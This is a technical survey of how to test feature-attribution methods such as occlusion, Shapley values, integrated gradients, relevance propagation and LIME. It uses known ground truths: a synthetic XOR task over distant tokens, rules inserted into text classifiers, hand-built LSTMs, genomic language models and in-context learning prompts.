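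The attribution methods explain the expected label, P(1) + 2 × P(2), where P(1) and P(2) are the classifier's probabilities for labels 1 and 2. For a perfect classifier, this number equals the label. A very confident classifier's output barely changes around its inputs, which puts plain gradients at a disadvantage. Training a network to predict the label as a single number, then rounding that number to the nearest label, may reduce the problem. The experimenter treats a letter as absent by replacing its bit with a random one, which produces only the kind of input used in training.

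Three control tasks use the same sequences with different labels, and each requires its own classifier. The first replaces the contribution of A–B with the bit of A, the second replaces it with the bit of B, and the third replaces it with the sum of the two bits. In the third task, A and B both matter but don't interact, so their pair score should be zero.

In the suppressor condition, I and J each hold a 1 with probability 10%. Whenever I holds a 1, the generator flips the bit of A after computing the label. A and B then predict their part of the label with 90% accuracy. Using I as well corrects the errors, although I alone has no association with the label. J doesn't help predict the label. The experimenter records two ground truths, one with the letters associated with the label and one that also includes I.

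For example, the main task might draw d = 150 and place A1 at position 23, B0 at 173, E0 at 88 and F1 at 89. Both pairs differ, so the label is 2. With random bits as the baseline and a perfect classifier, each of these four tokens has an occlusion score of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/4. All other positions score 0. The interaction is 1/2 for A–B and E–F, and 0 for every other pair. The distant pair and the adjacent pair should therefore receive identical scores. If the classifier's outputs are correct for all the altered inputs, consistently lower scores for A and B than for E and F across many placements suggest a flaw in the attribution method.

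## Checking that the classifier uses both positions

The expected scores in that example assume that the classifier has learned the rule perfectly. A trained classifier may not have learned it, may apply it only when A and B are close together, or may reach the right labels by a shortcut. In these cases, low scores for A or B could be correct, so the rule can serve as ground truth only if the classifier has been shown to follow it.

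### Accuracy at each distance

Overall accuracy can hide a failure at long range. Suppose the classifier always gets E–F right, gets A–B right up to distance 150, and guesses beyond that. Distances from 151 to 180 make up a sixth of the generated data, and the classifier is right half the time on them, so its overall accuracy is 92%. If the experimenter had drawn the positions of A and B at random, overall accuracy would be 97%. The experimenter should report accuracy separately for each of the nine test distances.

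A classifier that always answers 1 has an accuracy of 50%, because half of all labels are 1. A classifier that has learned E–F but guesses A–B has the same accuracy. The mean squared error of the expected label distinguishes the two. It is 0.5 for a constant output of 1, 0.25 for a classifier that adds 1/2 to the correct E–F contribution, and 0 for a perfect classifier.

If accuracy drops with distance, the classifier may be failing to read even one distant token, rather than failing to combine the two bits. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, trained transformers to label strings by their first symbol. Transformers trained on strings of 10 to 300 symbols made errors on strings of 1,000. The control tasks that use only A's bit or only B's bit can reveal this failure.

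### A second model without the rule

Bastings and colleagues tested their classifiers on texts that all contained the inserted rule. Models trained with the rule reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained only on the original texts scored 50%. The ordinary words therefore didn't predict the label.

However, the second model was trained without the inserted tokens, so its failure does not rule out a shortcut that uses them. For example, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy by inferring the order of two distant tokens from the position of only one, and a model trained without the inserted tokens would still score at chance.

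Generated data allow a stricter control. The experimenter computes the labels, then redraws the bits of A and B at random and trains a new classifier on the altered sequences. Apart from sampling error, its accuracy on new sequences altered in the same way should be 50%, and its mean squared error should be no lower than 0.25. A better result means that something else in the sequence predicts the A–B contribution. Redrawing only the bit of A tests whether B and the rest of the sequence are enough to predict it.

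### The double-replacement test

The double-replacement test measures directly whether the classifier combines two positions i and j. The experimenter runs the classifier on the original sequence x, on copies with i or j replaced, and on a copy with both replaced, then applies the interaction formula to the four outputs:

interaction = f(x) − f(x with i replaced) − f(x with j replaced) + f(x with both replaced)

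In the generated task, replacing a letter means flipping its bit, which keeps every altered sequence within the kind used in training.

A version with two labels, "same" and "different", and only the pair A–B makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The classifier's logit is its raw output before conversion to a probability, and a positive logit favours "different". The sequence has A1 at position 23 and B0 at position 173. Three imaginary classifiers might give these logits:

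| Classifier | Original | A flipped | B flipped | Both flipped | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the rule | 4.0 | −3.8 | −4.2 | 3.9 | 15.9 |
| Uses only A | 4.0 | −4.1 | 3.9 | −4.0 | 0.2 |
| Has learned the rule only at short range | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three classify the original sequence correctly, but only the first combines A and B.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. A classifier with the logit −4 + 3x + 3y has no interaction in logits, but it has one of 0.36 in probabilities at x = y = 1. The test should therefore use the same output as the attribution methods. For XOR, the scale affects only the size of the interaction, because flipping A reverses the direction of B's effect and any increasing transformation of the output preserves that reversal.

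In the full task, where f is the expected label, a perfect classifier has an interaction of 2 for A–B or E–F if the two bits in the pair differ and −2 if they match. Decoy pairs such as C–D and mixed pairs such as A–C should give 0. The experimenter runs the test on the 1,000 sequences at each distance, reverses the sign where the bits match, and reports the average.

The average determines what an exact pair score should be at each distance. With random bits as the baseline, that score is a quarter of the measured interaction. The experimenter should also report how often the classifier gets all four answers right, since a classifier with 98% accuracy may make a mistake in up to 8% of the sets of four.

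If an attribution method replaces tokens with a mask, a separate double-replacement test with that mask is required, because the rule doesn't define an output for masked tokens.

### Replacing the filler

The last check redraws all 190 filler tokens at once and leaves the letters in place. The output should hardly change. Flipping A changes a perfect classifier's expected label by 1, so a change of 0.01 from new filler is negligible, but a change of 0.3 means the classifier relies on tokens outside the rule. Redrawing the tokens together exposes small effects that add up, and redrawing them one at a time then locates the source. Flipping the decoys' bits should also have no effect.

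### When a check fails

If accuracy falls with distance, the classifier may need more data, a new random initialisation or a different optimiser. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), transformers learned to compute parities of a few positions, but with standard stochastic gradient descent they converged only in a few small cases. More detailed feedback may also help. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers could not learn whether a graph contained a given edge until they were given feedback on every edge during training. If the failure persists, the experimenter should limit the attribution test to distances at which the classifier passes.

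Another option is to keep only sequences that pass the double-replacement test, but the report should state how many remain at each distance, because the remaining distant pairs may be unusual. For instance, they may lie near the ends of the sequence.

A second model that beats chance points to a leak in the data, so the experimenter has to fix the generator and retrain. If the main classifier is accurate but the interaction is near zero, the classifier is using a shortcut and the task needs a new design. If filler affects the output, more varied training data may help. If it doesn't, the measured effects should replace the rule as ground truth.

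### Three sources of assurance

Researchers have used hand-built networks, small models trained to perfect accuracy on a formal language, and models trained on real data with an inserted rule.

| Source | What the experimenter knows | What remains uncertain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built network | The whole computation | Whether trained networks behave similarly | Someone must design the weights |
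| Small model with perfect accuracy | The output on all tested strings | How the network computes it | Small networks and artificial data |
| Real data with an inserted rule | That the inserted tokens decide the label | How the model uses the ordinary text | Two models for each rule and dataset |

Hao's networks are built by hand to follow the rule, so there is no doubt that they do, but a hand-built solution can be very different from a trained one. For example, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes parity (whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s). Its accuracy was extremely sensitive to a single weight, and transformers with the same layout failed to learn parity in training.

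Jumelet and Zuidema trained one-layer networks with a hidden state of 20 numbers until they made no errors on either the training strings or the held-out 20%. They argue that a network can get a perfect score only by using the grammatical rules. This argument is convincing if the test strings include cases where a shortcut fails. It is weaker for individual strings, since a perfect network can reject some of the bracket strings without comparing any pair of brackets.

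Bastings and colleagues used BERT (a pre-trained transformer) and a recurrent network. Adding the rule enlarged each dataset by 20% and lowered average accuracy on the original texts by at most 0.6 percentage points. They combined real and synthetic data because findings from fully synthetic data or hand-built networks may not hold for real datasets. However, the ground truth covers only the inserted tokens. An ordinary word might still influence the output slightly, and its correct attribution score is unknown.

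### Correct answers and the computation behind them

Even perfect accuracy doesn't determine how a network computes its output. For example, *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) describes constructions with two, three and four layers that compute parity by different means. A critic could therefore object that a trained classifier has no known ground truth, however well it performs.

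The objection is weak against occlusion and exact Shapley values, because they depend only on outputs that the experimenter can measure. The double-replacement test shows whether the classifier combines A and B on a given input, at least for the replacement used, because this also depends only on inputs and outputs.

This reply only partly works for gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which don't depend on those outputs alone. If one of these methods gives A a score near zero while flipping A changes the label, the score is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour. The score could still accurately describe some part of the internal computation, but checking that requires a network whose computation is known.

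### Why some models never learn the rule

XOR is parity for two bits, and parity over a whole string is known to be hard for transformers to learn. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this difficulty through average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. Parity over n bits has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the output, while XOR of two fixed positions has an average sensitivity of 2 regardless of the string's length.

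A transformer gathers information from other positions through weighted averages, so a single bit in a long string usually has little influence. To make every bit decisive, the network must have large weights or amplify tiny differences when it normalises its internal values. Hahn and Rofin prove that on long strings such a network is also extremely sensitive to changes in its own weights. Solutions are therefore isolated points that training has difficulty finding. In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, this sensitivity to weights grew with length for parity but barely changed for three functions that are less sensitive to single-bit changes. They acknowledge that the proof concerns very long inputs and where solutions lie, not how training proceeds.

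Transformers can represent parity, but they can be hard to train on it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one layer is too few but two are enough, and give a four-layer construction that avoids the unrealistic assumptions of earlier ones. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on strings of 8 bits, of which only 256 exist. With 65,536 training examples, even accuracy on the training data was only 49.7% to 59.1%. Hahn and Rofin trained networks successfully at 25 bits, so the outcome depends on the architecture and training. Other networks can have the same difficulty. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a form of gradient descent fails on any fixed parity above a minimal size in networks with one hidden layer.

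Theoretical results are more encouraging for parities of two positions. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) bound the error on new inputs, assuming that training finds a solution with small weights and low sensitivity to changes in them. One term in the bound grows with the cube of the number of positions combined, which is 8 for two positions and 8 million for 200. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that certain fully connected networks need at least on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ training steps to learn a parity of k positions among n. For n = 200, ignoring constant factors, the conjectured minimum is 200 steps for two positions and 40,000 for three.

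Experiments suggest that finding the positions can be harder than combining them. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers could learn the parity of a few fixed positions, but at each length from 64 bits upwards, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. When the input specified which two or three positions to use, the transformers did not learn the task, although they could retrieve a single specified bit at every length tested. The theory based on average sensitivity predicted no difficulty with this task, and it matched six of nine results across all the tasks to which it applied.

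The XOR generator also requires the classifier to find the positions, but by their letters rather than by an index. This may be easier, and the generator's 180,000 training sequences are almost three times as many as in the largest training set in that study. An experimenter should still plan for several runs and expect some to fail.

Average sensitivity cannot explain a failure that occurs only at long range, because XOR has the same sensitivity at every distance. A more direct explanation is that recurrent networks read a sequence one position at a time and carry a state of fixed size, so they must retain the first bit through every update until they reach the second. During training, the signal that links the label to the first bit also passes back through these updates. If each update shrinks that signal by 5%, 60% remains after 10 steps but only 0.05% after 150. LSTMs, which are recurrent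 networks with a gated memory, reduce this shrinkage but aren't guaranteed to eliminate it.

Hahn and Rofin cite earlier work in which recurrent networks easily learned parity and applied it correctly to longer strings. Parity needs only one bit of memory, which the network updates at every step. In the A–B task, the network must keep a bit unchanged through up to 179 irrelevant tokens. Training on all distances may help, because the network can first learn to store the bit over short gaps.

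### Genomic models that had not learned the positions

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, tested whether five genomic language models had learned a positional rule. These models learn to predict DNA bases from other bases in the sequence. The test compared the likelihoods that the models assigned to different sequences, where a higher likelihood means that a sequence better fits the patterns the model has learned. It used no classifiers or attribution methods.

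The rule comes from the bacterium *E. coli*. A promoter, where the cell starts to copy a gene, contains two six-base motifs about 17 bases apart, the −35 box and the −10 box. If the −10 box is weak, two other elements can compensate, but only if they are in the right place. One is the UP element, a stretch rich in the bases A and T before the −35 box, and the other is the triplet TGT directly before the −10 box.

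The benchmark has 650 sequences of 100 bases. Five classes have 100 sequences each: natural promoters with an intact or a weak −10 box, synthetic promoters with an intact or a broken −10 box, and broken synthetic promoters with both compensating elements. The other three classes have 50 each: broken promoters with all elements added, natural compensated promoters, and scrambled controls. In the controls, the UP element lies after the −35 box, but their overall composition matches that of the compensated promoters. In the standard layout, the UP element starts 38 bases before the −10 box.

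A model that had learned the rule would score compensated promoters higher than both broken and scrambled ones. The table shows how often each model did so, where chance is 0.5. The last four rows are for simple scoring formulas based on known biology.

| Model | Compensated above broken | Compensated above scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Evo2-1B | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| NT-500M | 0.54 | 0.40 |
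| GROVER | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Caduceus | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Formula with fixed positions | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Formula with relative positions | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Thermodynamic formula | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Formula without positions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Only HyenaDNA scored compensated promoters higher than broken ones more often than chance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not score the correct position higher than incorrect ones. The formulas succeed because Cheng and Zhang wrote the rule into them, so the formulas' success proves that the task is solvable but not that a network could learn the rule from data.

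Further tests on three of the models suggested that composition was the explanation. Likelihood rose with the share of A and T (correlations of 0.96 for Evo2-1B, 0.87 for Caduceus and 0.78 for HyenaDNA). None of the three reliably gave higher likelihood to motifs in the correct reading direction. Likelihood peaked at a spacing of 14 bases between the boxes for HyenaDNA, 15 for Evo2-1B and 20 for Caduceus, rather than at the natural 17.

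Removing the UP element lowered HyenaDNA's log-likelihood by 3.70, but moving the element behind the −10 box lowered it by only 0.46. Cheng and Zhang also tried nine other positions. Except at two where the element overlapped a box, the log-likelihood stayed within 0.5 of its value at the correct position. With 30 sequences per position and a standard deviation of about 4, differences this small could be due to chance.

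The same caution applies to two of the paper's stronger claims. Evo2-1B and Caduceus preferred the UP element in the wrong place, but only by 0.55 and 0.75. The claim that composition matters 46 times as much as position comes from HyenaDNA alone, and it compares raising the share of A and T from 30% to 80% with moving one short element. A fairer comparison is between removing that element and moving it, and removing it had about eight times the effect.

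The models may also have lacked suitable training data. HyenaDNA was trained on the human genome, and it rated broken synthetic promoters above intact ones, so it had not learned the standard −10 box. Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as trained on bacteria, but the title of the GROVER paper in their reference list refers to the human genome. So the results don't prove that such architectures cannot learn positional rules.

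The reason for the failure does not matter for attribution. An accurate method applied to HyenaDNA's likelihoods could credit the A and T bases of the UP element, but it could not reveal a positional rule that the model had not learned. The models may still combine the UP element with the −10 box in some other way. The double-replacement test would need a fourth combination to check this, an intact −10 box with an UP element, which no class contains.

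## What per-position scores find

The genomic models followed no positional rule that attribution methods could find. The networks in three older tests did follow a known rule, so the scores can be checked against it. Later work examines transformers and language models.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs to add two numbers in a sequence and 50 to subtract the second from the first. They trained the networks on sequences of 4 to 10 positions and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14, where all remained accurate (mean squared error below 0.0001). The two numbers in a test sequence were about 5 positions apart on average and at most 13.

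For each method, Arras and colleagues measured the correlation between each decisive position's score and the number there, and the share of the total absolute score that fell on the two decisive positions. A perfect method would have correlations of 1 and 1 for addition and 1 and −1 for subtraction, with a share of 100% for both. A method that spread its scores evenly would have a share of about 15%.

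The results depend on how a method handles an LSTM's gates. At step t, the network updates its memory c as follows:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here g is new content, and the gates f and i, numbers between 0 and 1, set how much old memory stays and how much new content enters. Layer-wise relevance propagation must divide the credit for a product such as i × g between gate and content. Arras and colleagues compared versions that give all the credit to the content, split it equally, or split it in proportion to the two units' inputs. They also tested contextual decomposition, which linearly approximates an LSTM's activation functions to separate a chosen word's contribution from the rest.

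| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |
| Relevance propagation, all to content | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 and −0.50 | 49% |
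| Relevance propagation, equal split | 0.29 and 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |
| Relevance propagation, proportional split | 0.01 and 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |

Four methods pass on addition, but only two of them pass on subtraction, because subtraction depends on the order of the numbers. A network can add numbers without tracking which came first, but it has to use its gates to track this when it subtracts. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its linear approximation inaccurate.

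They attribute occlusion's failure to the network's training, in which it always received two numbers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 75% of occlusion's score fell on the other 11 or 12 positions, and occluding any of those positions leaves both numbers in place. Occlusion sets both channels of a position to zero, which no training sequence contained. The network may respond oddly to such a position, in which case the scores correctly measure the effect of this replacement, but the replacement is badly chosen.

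*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for assigning the gate no credit. The first is that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The second is mathematical. If the product of gate and content is approximated by a first-order expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero, the whole first-order term belongs to the content, because at that point the content is zero and the gate is unchanged.

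Passing the subtraction test is a modest achievement because, once the order is known, the output is a linear function of the two numbers, and gradient times input is exact on linear functions. Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. It also ranks methods differently from their test on real text, in which they deleted up to three high-scoring words from film-review sentences and measured the loss of accuracy. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by occlusion scores 100, contextual decomposition scored 92, although it had failed on subtraction, while gradient times input scored only 66. Relevance propagation that assigns all credit to the content did well on both tests, scoring 97 on the text.

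### Two hand-built networks for the same rule

Hao's hand-built LSTMs show a weakness in that version of relevance propagation. Two of them detect the pairs ab, bc, cd and dc at any distance. For any given string, both produce the same label, but they compute it differently.

The counter-based network has seven counters. Four count the occurrences of a, b, c and d. The other three count each b, c or d that completes one of the four pairs with an earlier symbol. After aacb, the first four counters are at 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the other three are at 1, 0 and 0, because the b completes a pair with an earlier a. The network's answer depends only on the last three counters, so an a affects it only by opening the gate that lets a later b be counted.

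The automaton-based network stores its current state and the latest symbol, and overwrites both at every step. The state records the relevant information about the string so far, such as whether a pair is already complete. The new content at each step comes only from the current symbol, and the previous state affects the update only through the gate that selects where this content goes.

For aacb, the correct answer depends on the b and on at least one a, while the c is irrelevant. The methods give these scores for the label "contains a pair", where + means a positive score:

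| Method | Counter network: a, a, c, b | Automaton network: a, a, c, b |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0, + | 0, +, +, + |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 0, + | 0, 0, 0, + |
| Integrated gradients | +, +, 0, + | no clear pattern |
| Relevance propagation | 0, 0, 0, + | 0, 0, 0, + |

On the counter network, occlusion misses both copies of a because either one is enough, as under OR. Gradient times input misses them because the gate is already fully open, so small changes to an a have no effect. Relevance propagation misses them because Hao uses the version that assigns no relevance to gates, and here the first symbol of a pair acts only through a gate. This also happens when there is only one a. In the subtraction task, both numbers had to enter the memory as content, so the same rule could succeed there.

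Integrated gradients finds all three symbols because it starts from an all-zero input, where the gate is closed. With Hao's weights, the gate opens about 40% of the way to the real input. The output then jumps from 0 to about 0.27, and the method attributes this jump equally to the two copies of *a*, about 0.13 each. The output rises by another 0.27 on the rest of the path, and the method attributes that rise to *b*.

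Occlusion's errors on the automaton network come from its baseline, a vector of zeros, which resets this network to its initial state. Occluding a symbol therefore also erases everything before it. Occluding the c leaves only the final b, which is not a pair, so the irrelevant c gets a positive score. Occluding the first a leaves acb, which still contains a pair, so the first a scores 0.

To compare the methods, Hao took 100 random strings that contained a pair and repeatedly removed the highest-scoring symbol, recomputing the scores each time, until no pair was left. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

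| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random removal | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients comes close to the optimum on the counter network but is hardly better than chance on the automaton network. The three methods at 96.0% score only the last symbol on the automaton network, so they remove symbols from the end of the string, and the beginning that remains usually contains a pair even when it is short. Occlusion reaches 52.6% on the same network, although its scores for aacb are partly wrong. The removal test rewards a method for destroying many overlapping pairs quickly, which is different from identifying the two members of one pair. Hao does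 not report string lengths or results by distance.

A third network predicts the next closing bracket, using its memory as a stack of unclosed brackets. All the gradient-based methods score every position 0 because the network is saturated. Relevance propagation highlights the matching bracket and sometimes gives other unclosed brackets weaker scores. This fits the explanation above, since the network copies the bracket's type through its memory as content. Relevance propagation's ability to find a position therefore seems to depend on how the network uses that position, which is unknown for a trained network.

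Even networks that always agree on the label can get different scores. Hao built three versions of the counter network whose counter steps differ by less than 0.001. Integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps for them.

### Inserted rules in text classifiers

Two of the rules that Bastings and colleagues inserted into real text depend on a pair of tokens at most 50 positions apart. In the ordered-pair rule, the order of the two tokens determines the label. In the token-in-context rule, one token indicates the label only if the other is present.

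The two measures are precision at k and mean rank, both averaged over the test texts. For a text with k decisive tokens, precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that are decisive, and the rank is the position of the lowest-ranked decisive token. If a text's two decisive tokens rank 1st and 26th, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 26. With two decisive tokens per text, a perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 2. Mean rank is useful because precision at k doesn't show how badly a method ranks the token it misses.

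Each cell in the table lists precision at 2 for SST2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole reviews) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments). For the LSTM, random rankings have a precision of 0.01 to 0.10.

| Method | BERT, ordered pair | BERT, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | LSTM, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 |
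| Gradient times input | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 |

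No method works well in every case. The length of the gradient is nearly perfect on BERT, with a mean rank of 2 in all six cases, but on the LSTM its precision is close to 0.5, the value it would have if it ranked one of the two tokens near the top and missed the other. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

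The details of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, lowers precision to between 0.34 and 0.46 on these rules. Positive and negative components can cancel in an average but not in a length. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from zero to a mask token raises precision on the ordered pair in SST2 from 0.31 to 0.71. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 has little effect with either baseline. These results come from one trained model per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

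An attribution method that finds a single decisive token can fail when the label depends on two. On the LSTM, gradient times input has perfect precision on all three datasets when a single token sets the label. With the token-in-context rule on IMDB, its precision falls to 0.35 and its mean rank is 212, compared with 161 for random rankings. It must often rank one of the two tokens near the bottom. Tokens are ranked from the most positive score to the most negative, so a strongly negative score would put a token there. If that is the cause, ranking by absolute value would find it.

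Most methods do worse on IMDB than on SST2, but this does not show that distance is the reason. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, so the decisive tokens can be further apart, but there are also more irrelevant tokens that a method could rank above them.

### Finding the decisive example in a prompt

A language model can also act as a classifier, with its answer to a prompt as the label. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Each prompt contained examples of a task followed by a question. All but one of the examples fitted two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them. The remaining example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed that the rule was to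 add two.

The task involves an interaction because the model has to compare the decisive example with at least one other, though any ambiguous example can serve for the comparison. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. They added up the token scores in each example and checked whether the decisive example had the highest total, or one of the two highest. With ten examples, a random ranking would put the decisive example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

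Erasing whole examples generally worked best, followed by the length of the gradient. Integrated gradients was the worst gradient-based method on all six tasks. The gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models. On the smallest model, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, while chance accuracy fell. Three tasks were hard for every method.

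Even erasure often failed, which raises doubts about what the ground truth was. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on five tasks, each with two possible rules, A and B. The middle columns show how often the model still answered correctly after the decisive example was removed.

| Task | Correct without it, rule A | Correct without it, rule B | Erasure ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter by position or by difference | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
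| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb or object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In three tasks, the model almost always follows rule A when the examples are ambiguous. Rule A is correct in half of the questions, and in those questions the decisive example makes little difference to the answer. Erasure ranks the decisive example first in 50% to 56% of cases, about what one would expect if it succeeded only when the example mattered. Its misses may therefore reflect the model's behavior accurately. This does not explain the last task, where the model's preference is about as weak as in "add or multiply" but erasure does far worse.

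The successes are also less certain than they look. In "add or multiply", the ambiguous examples all have the same number of letters and only the decisive one differs, so a method that simply favours the unusual example would find it. The prompts contain no decoy examples to rule this out.

Ye and colleagues also let a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write out its reasoning before answering "add or multiply". Gradient length then ranked the decisive example in the top two in 37.6% of cases and first in 12.4%, compared with 17.4% and 11.3% for erasure. Erasure assigned 82% of its score to the model's written reasoning. That may be accurate, since the final answer can depend on the examples through the reasoning, but it doesn't show the user which example was decisive.

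### Transformers and additive explanations

LIME's regression adds up one weight for each word present. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without position information cannot compute such a sum for texts of varying length, except in trivial cases.

The proof uses a text that repeats a single word. Attention replaces a set of vectors with their weighted average, where the weights add up to 1. The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, and this holds at every layer, so the transformer gives the same output for "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". An additive model would add the weight of "perfect" each time the word appears.

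Real transformers receive position information and could in theory use it to tell the lengths apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size could not learn to do this for all texts. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels came from an additive rule. When they tested the models on repetitions of "perfect", the output stayed almost constant.

This means LIME's weights can't accurately predict the output after deleting arbitrary groups of words. The proof has less force if the analyst replaces words with a mask, because the length then stays fixed. A plain average over a fixed number of positions is additive, but deleting words changes that number, which can itself create an interaction. Suppose a network averages three values, 1, 1 and 0. Deleting one of the 1s gives an average of 1/2, and deleting both gives 0. The interaction between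 them is 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = −1/3, although the network only averages. Replacing each 1 with a 0 instead gives an interaction of 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 0. In a sequence of 200 positions with two 1s and otherwise 0s, the interaction from deletion is only about 1% of each token's own effect. It could be larger if attention concentrated on a few tokens.

A method whose predictions are inaccurate can still rank tokens well. Leemann and colleagues deleted words from film reviews in order of their scores. On BERT, LIME had an error score of 0.024, almost the same as the best alternative at 0.023. On GPT-2, LIME had an error score of 0.230, compared with 0.042 for SHAP. Bastings and colleagues also got mixed results with LIME on BERT, ranging from mediocre to fairly good. LIME can therefore still be useful for finding decisive tokens, despite the proof.

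Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement called SLALOM, which gives each token two scores. The value v is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines its weight among the other tokens:

f = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) × vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

A word such as "the" can have a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweigh it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

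However, SLALOM cannot represent the rules most relevant here, the ordered pair and XOR. It cannot represent the ordered pair because it gives the same output for any order of the same tokens. For XOR, the denominator is always positive, so the sign of f depends only on the numerator, which is a sum of separate contributions. The numerator would have to be positive for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) and negative for (0,0) and (1,1). But the first two numerators add up to the same total as the last two, so one total cannot be positive and the other negative. Moving the threshold away from zero doesn't help, because subtracting a constant from every value leaves the same contradiction. SLALOM's two scores per token improve on one, but they do not include a score for a particular pair.

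### Separating order from presence

Most per-position methods remove or alter tokens without moving them, so they can give the same scores to classifiers that treat order differently. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 only if tokens A and B are both present, and another also requires A to come first. On a text with A before B, both classifiers output 1, and both output 0 if either token is removed. Occlusion and Shapley values therefore give each token the same score under both classifiers.

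Swapping A and B distinguishes the classifiers, because only the second one's output changes. Order-sensitive Shapley values and OrdShap build on this idea by varying the order of the tokens as well as which ones are present, and they report the effect of order separately. In the example, a score for order would be zero for the first classifier and nonzero for the second.

The choice of rearrangement matters in a test of distance. Swapping A and B keeps the same positions occupied and the distance unchanged, whereas moving only A changes its position, its distance from B, and possibly their order. If only A is moved, a classifier that ignores order but fails on distant pairs would appear sensitive to order. In the XOR task with A and B, the label does not depend on which letter comes first, so swapping them should not change a perfect classifier's output.

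### Whether distance matters

None of the tests described here varies distance alone, and none of the studies breaks down its results by distance. Ye and colleagues report accuracy by the position of the decisive example, and the pattern differs between tasks and methods. On the verb-or-object task, for example, erasure and gradient length did better when that example came early. On a simple recall task, integrated gradients did better when it came late. Moving the example changes both its distance from the question and its place in the prompt, so a position bias could produce the same patterns as an effect of distance.

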